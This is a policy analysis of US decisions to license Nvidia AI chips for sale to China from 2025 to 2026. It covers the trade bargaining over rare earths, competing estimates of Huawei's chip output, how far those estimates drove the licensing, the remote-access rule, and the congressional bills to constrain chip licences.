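Chinese buyers may end up paying the charge. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) suggested that supply was so tight that Nvidia could raise its prices enough to offset it. The reported Chinese price of $27,000 is some evidence against this, since American online sellers asked $30,000 to $34,000. But large American customers negotiate discounts and may pay less than $27,000.

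### Chips for rare earths

A trade concession could be worth far more than the charges. China processes most of the world's rare earths, and when it held back export licences in 2025, car makers and other manufacturers risked running out of magnets. Lutnick later suggested that the H20 licences were part of a deal to get the magnets back, although Bessent had told senators there was no such deal.

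The order of events makes even Lutnick's version less impressive. According to Rhodium Group, China restricted licences for rare earths and magnets after BIS issued its guidance on Ascend chips. The United States then restricted chip-design software to gain more leverage, and later lifted that restriction. If the H20 was part of the settlement, the United States eased its chip controls to regain supplies of rare earths and magnets that its Ascend guidance had helped to cut off. Rhodium Group reads the reversal as an implicit admission that China's pressure had worked.

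It is harder to identify a concession China made in return for the H200. Reuters describes the sales as a special licensing agreement negotiated by Washington and Beijing, and Trump announced them after meeting Xi. But Beijing then kept most of the chips out of China. If it had given up something valuable for the H200, it would presumably have let Chinese companies use the chip. Perhaps Beijing wanted the option to buy H200s in case Huawei's production disappointed, but it would not have given up much for that.

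Beijing reacted more sharply in November 2026, when BIS restricted overseas data centres and exports to five more countries. China's Commerce Ministry said the new rules departed from "the important consensus reached by the two heads of state", according to Tao and Chi. The reaction suggests that American officials could get more in return for access to rented chips, which Chinese companies were using in large numbers, than for H200s, which Beijing was turning away. It does not prove there was a deal, since governments protest about many things.

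Even if the United States gets magnets by relaxing a security control, the deal gives China a reason to withhold them again the next time it wants a control relaxed.

### Which benefits need a strong Huawei

Supporters often present these benefits together, but some of them are larger when Huawei is a serious rival and others when it is not.

| Claimed benefit | If Huawei is weak | If Huawei is strong |
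|---|---|---|
| Revenue for Nvidia | Large, if Nvidia has chips to spare | Smaller, because buyers can refuse or demand a lower price |
| Income from the charges | Rises with sales | Falls with sales |
| Bargaining power | Greater, because China has no substitute | Slight |
| Keeping developers on CUDA | Less to gain, because most will stay anyway | More to gain, but harder to achieve |
| Limiting Huawei abroad | Little to limit | Potentially large |

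The United States can gain revenue, the charges and bargaining power from chip sales to China even if Huawei is weak. These benefits are greatest when Chinese companies have no other supplier, which is also when an H200 adds most to China's computing power. The arguments about developers and third countries apply only if Huawei is capable and has enough chips to supply customers who might otherwise buy from Nvidia. The displacement of American orders is a drawback however strong Huawei is, because it depends on how much TSMC and the memory makers can produce.

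Nvidia warned in its report to the government that Huawei could meet the world's demand for AI chips. The report supports only the arguments that depend on Nvidia having a strong rival. The more accurate the warning was, the less Nvidia could expect to earn in China.

Supporters can avoid the contradiction by arguing that the benefits come at different times. Huawei may be too weak to take much of Nvidia's business in 2026 but strong enough to compete for it in Jakarta in 2030. That argument justifies a licence now only if today's sales influence which chips and software people choose in 2030. By late October 2026, Nvidia had sold Chinese companies at most about 120,000 H200s, very few to have that effect.

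## Whether capability assessments drive the decisions or justify them

Officials may have believed what they said about Huawei but licensed chips for other reasons. Trump wanted to preserve his trade truce with Xi, Nvidia was lobbying hard, and the government took a share of the sales. By late 2026 the administration also faced pressure from Congress and from an investigation into chip diversion. If estimates of Chinese capability drove the decisions, policy should have changed when the estimates did, whereas officials who mainly needed a justification would have picked whichever estimate suited a choice they had already made.

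### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Estimates of Chinese capability | Officials revise an estimate, and licensing policy then moves in the same direction |
| The trade truce | Controls loosen when Washington wants something from Beijing, and new restrictions wait while talks are delicate |
| Nvidia's lobbying | Controls loosen soon after Huang has seen the president |
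| The charges on sales | The government favours the chips that would earn it the most |
| Congress and enforcement cases | Controls tighten after votes, hearings or scandals |

The influence of lobbying is hard to separate from that of capability assessments, because Nvidia's pitch was largely about Huawei. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Huang had convinced key officials that having an American company serve China was good for the United States. If he convinced them by arguing that Huawei would soon sell a million chips a year, both the lobbying and the estimate caused the decision.

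### The H20, the B30A and the H200

Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. A month later the government promised to license the H20, though no official had published a higher figure since his testimony. The timing fits lobbying and trade much better than a new assessment of Huawei's capability. Nvidia announced the reversal four days after Huang met Trump, while Washington was trying to secure Chinese magnets. The charges can't explain the reversal, because Nvidia agreed to pay 15 percent only in August, after the government had assured it of licenses.

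This is good evidence that Kessler's number did not drive the decision, but weaker evidence about what other officials believed. Lutnick and Sacks, who defended the sale, may have trusted figures closer to Nvidia's, which were five times as high as Kessler's. Sacks at least argued consistently. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* describes him urging Senate Republicans in September 2025 to drop a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers first. At the time, he was also warning that China was rapidly reducing its reliance on American chips.

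Most of the rival explanations don't easily account for the refusal of the B30A that autumn. Huang had asked Trump to bring up chip sales with the Chinese, and Axios reported that Huang's influence briefly came into question afterwards. Trump could have offered the chip as part of the truce but didn't. The B30A, a version of Blackwell, would presumably have earned the Treasury at least as much per chip as the H200. A belief about how far Nvidia was ahead of Huawei may have helped limit what Huang could obtain.

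The evidence that a capability assessment drove the H200 decision is mixed. Officials reportedly expected Huawei to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, far more than Kessler's figure, and Trump allowed a much better chip. But the public evidence gave reason to lower estimates of what China could make alone, because TechInsights had found foreign dies and memory in the 910C in October 2025. The officials' figure also became public only after Trump's announcement, through unnamed sources, and the announcement again came within days of a meeting between Huang and Trump.

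Epoch AI expects Huawei to finish about 430,000 910Cs in 2026. If officials licensed the H200 because they expected a few million, they had a reason to reconsider, but BIS kept the January rule. Officials may have seen little point in reopening the question because Beijing was holding back most of the H200s anyway.

Congress may have influenced the terms of that rule. BIS required exporters to show that Chinese orders would not delay American ones, a requirement similar to one in the bill Sacks had opposed. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* reports that administration officials had telephoned lawmakers, including House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, to ask them to oppose the bill, and that Congress left the provision out of the 2026 defence law. BIS adopted its version a few weeks later, in a form it could administer and change by itself.

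### The overseas computing rule

The November 2026 rule seems to have come without a new official estimate of Chinese chip output. BIS's press release justified the rule by the risk of circumvention, and Morrison Foerster's summary mentions no such estimate. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS also did not quantify the computing involved. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes" and did not mention Huawei.

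If the administration still believed the reasoning that reportedly lay behind the H200 decision, it should have hesitated to cut Chinese companies off from rented Nvidia chips. By that reasoning, if Huawei could make a few million good chips a year, companies that lost the rented chips would become Huawei's customers.

Enforcement explains the rule's date much better. Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. Investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Shortly before the rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department push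 back on criticism.

Officials had long known about the problem. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The House had already passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler to extend export controls to remote access. BIS had also said in May 2025 that it would replace the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, so some new regulation was due anyway. The scandal probably explains why the rule appeared that week, and perhaps how strict it was, but not why officials wanted one.

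The truce explains the rule's delay well, but it doesn't explain the rule itself well. The administration issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi for the third time that year, which is a strange time to choose if preserving good relations came first. But Treasury Secretary Bessent had just complained that Commerce was late in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, and added that he understood both sides. Trump's remark, reported by ABC News, was a guess about someone else's motives, but it is unusually direct evidence that he considers the trade relationship a normal reason to delay a chip restriction.

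### What the record can show about motive

Timing can rule out an assessment as the cause of a decision more easily than it can confirm it. To show that an estimate drove the H200 decision, a historian would want an assessment written before 8 December 2025 and some sign that Trump or Lutnick had relied on it. No such document is public, though a classified one may exist. Officials may also have had estimates in July 2025 and November 2026, even though none was published.

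The record shows that Chinese capability was not the only reason for the decisions. Officials described the H20 licences as part of a bargain over magnets, and the November rule followed a scandal. Most plausibly, politics largely determined when policy changed, while beliefs about Huawei helped determine which chip officials were willing to let companies sell. The charges seem to have been a by-product, since they raised little money and came too late to explain the first reversal.

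Officials who want flexibility also have little reason to publish an estimate. If the administration had published a figure of 3 million 910Cs, rather than leaving the estimate at an anonymous "few million", it would have committed itself to reconsidering if Huawei made only 430,000.

### Who makes the assessments

BIS sees more of the trade than any outsider because it has licence applications and exporters' records, and its agents can inspect overseas buyers. But the bureau has to defend its own rules and budget, and it may lack the people to judge a model of chip factories. In January 2026 Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said that BIS had lost career technical experts over the previous year, which had "significantly undermined" its work, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam*. Kamlager-Dove and a Republican colleague, Jefferson Shreve, proposed letting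 the bureau hire 25 specialists at competitive pay. Congress was then preparing to give BIS $235 million, less than the $303 million Kessler had requested.

US intelligence agencies may know things about SMIC's yields or CXMT's memory lines that nobody else outside China knows, and they have no commercial interest in chip sales. But their findings normally stay secret, so outside engineers can't correct mistakes, and officials can quote only the parts that support their position.

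Nvidia has a different advantage because its Chinese customers tell it what they want and what rivals offer them. It put little of that knowledge into its report to the government, and it gains from a high estimate of Huawei if officials respond by letting Nvidia sell more. Lennart Heim told The Wire China that there were "good arguments against export controls", but that Nvidia was using technical terms to confuse people instead of making those arguments. Allen, who supports the controls, objected to the emphasis on quantity, arguing that having a lot of chips does not make a company competitive.

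Most of the detailed public work comes from outside government. TechInsights takes chips apart, so it can identify who made a die but not how many there are. SemiAnalysis models factories and sells research to people who trade on it, so it has commercial reasons both to be right and to keep some of its evidence private. Epoch AI publishes its assumptions, so anyone can see, for example, how heavily its 2026 figure depends on smuggled and stockpiled memory. McGuire helped design the chip controls and has defended them since. These interests and limits don't make an estimate wrong, but readers should know about them.

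These producers are also less independent of one another than they appear, so two officials who quote the same number may both have taken it from one source. Nvidia cited SemiAnalysis to show that Huawei was strong. Moolenaar's letter to Lutnick about the H200, published by the House Select Committee on China, cites SemiAnalysis to show that China was short of silicon and Epoch AI to show that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power.

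Moolenaar wrote that Huawei had been quick to present the 910C as a genuine competitor to Nvidia's chips. But the Reuters story he cites is headlined "U.S. Exaggerating Huawei's AI Chip Achievements, China State Media Quotes CEO as Saying", which suggests that Huawei's chief executive was playing the chips down.

### Requests for the evidence

Moolenaar's letter was the most direct attempt to check the White House's figures. He argued that with TSMC's dies cut off, it was "far from clear" that China could make the 910C at scale, or even at all. He asked for a briefing on the evidence by 15 January 2026. Departments usually give such briefings in private, so even a full answer would not have let outside analysts test the figure of a few million.

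Meeks and Warren used their power under the Export Control Reform Act to ask for the licence files. According to the Office of Congressman Gregory W. Meeks, they set a deadline of 12 January 2026 and wanted Kessler to brief their committees before BIS approved any H200 licence. They also pointed out in their letter that the Justice Department had recently called chips like the H200 "integral to modern military applications", while Commerce was preparing to license them.

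The records that Mast released in November 2026 under the same power reveal much more about what BIS approved than why. A demand for files can't obtain assessments that nobody wrote down.

In April 2026 the CIA, the National Security Agency and the State and Energy departments gave members of the House intelligence and foreign affairs committees a classified briefing on how export controls affected technological competition with China. Afterwards Mast and Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, said that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment had "strengthened America's advantage in the AI Arms Race". They accused China of trying to catch up through smuggling, remote access and distillation (training a model on the output of a better one).

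Their statement is hard to reconcile with the argument that controls have mostly helped Huawei. But the chairmen gave no figures, and they were using their own words rather than quoting the agencies. Mast had opposed the H200 sales since December. The chairmen did not list Commerce, which grants the licences, among the briefers, so it's unclear whether the committees heard the opposing argument from that department. Even if controls have widened the American lead to date, Nvidia could still lose the Chinese market in 2030 because of them, as Huang fears.

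### Bills to bind the decision

Eleven days after Trump announced the H200 sales, Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block individual licences by joint resolution. As drafted, it covered chips at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Commerce would have to notify Congress of a proposed licence and give it 30 days to pass a resolution. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, compares this to Congress's process for arms sales, in use since 1976. A president can veto a joint resolution, so opponents of a licence would probably need two-thirds of both chambers.

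The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, with one member voting present. Mast's amended version added a second tier of more powerful chips, including Blackwell, and barred BIS from licensing them for China for two years. Meeks would have preferred a ban on the H200 as well.

According to PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, the House bill would also require the Director of National Intelligence to produce a new assessment of China's chip production for fiscal year 2026. This would give Congress a judgement about Huawei from outside Commerce, the department that issues the licences. Commerce would have to write a strategy on which chips and tools countries of concern should be able to get. The intelligence assessment would not set the limits, though. A policy committee could change them by majority vote, but only 18 months after the strategy. Moolenaar's rolling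 threshold would have tied the limits much more closely to the intelligence.

The White House objected that the bill would limit the president's freedom to act. Sacks shared a post on X saying that the bill "handicaps Trump's ability" to position the United States favourably against China, commenting "Correct". He did not dispute anyone's estimate of Huawei. A president could want the freedom to act either because he uses chip licences in trade talks or because he expects Chinese capability to change quickly.

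Mast replied that his bill supported Trump's existing limits on the best chips and that his amendment drew on technical advice from the administration. Darrell Issa, the Republican who voted present, told the committee that "Congress is not a good regulator." He wanted any review to come at the start of an application so that it would not hold up production.

At the same meeting, the committee voted 47 to 0 for a bill by James Moylan, Guam's delegate, requiring an annual report on China's AI capabilities. The bill would not change the president's powers, which probably helps explain the unanimous vote. The report's usefulness would depend on whether it included production figures. If it did, its writers would have to compare each year's forecast with what happened, and an error like the one in the 2025 estimate would be harder to overlook. Moylan said the report would cover China's whole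 AI ecosystem, so it might include only a few pages on chips.

The AI OVERWATCH Act advanced further as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. In July 2026 it entered the Senate version with its Blackwell ban cut to 18 months, according to an account posted by Sen. Jim Banks (2026). The Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act joined it. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China and apply American controls to their companies if they refused.

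Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed the three bills. Much of the industry opposed them too. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) quotes trade groups, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, warning that "merely creating the impression" of more government control over American technology was harmful. The Dutch government objected to the MATCH Act on behalf of ASML.

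Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last holdout in Congress. He agreed on 3 December, the day Huang testified before the committee. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that BIS could still license the H200 case by case. Late on 8 December, congressional negotiators released the final text of the defence bill, which included all three measures. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) says the text had to go through the House Rules Committee before final votes in both chambers. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, says Congress was on track to pass it within days. As of 9 December, none of the three measures was law.

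A fixed ban ignores any progress Huawei makes in the meantime, but over 18 months that may not matter much. The ban would run until about the middle of 2028, when Huawei's best chip should be the Ascend 960, with roughly the H200's processing power. Even a sliding scale would not allow Blackwell by then, unless officials compared whole systems or accepted a very wide margin. The MATCH Act could have a larger effect on later assessments. If allies stopped selling China the equipment that SMIC and CXMT need, Huawei would have fewer chips.
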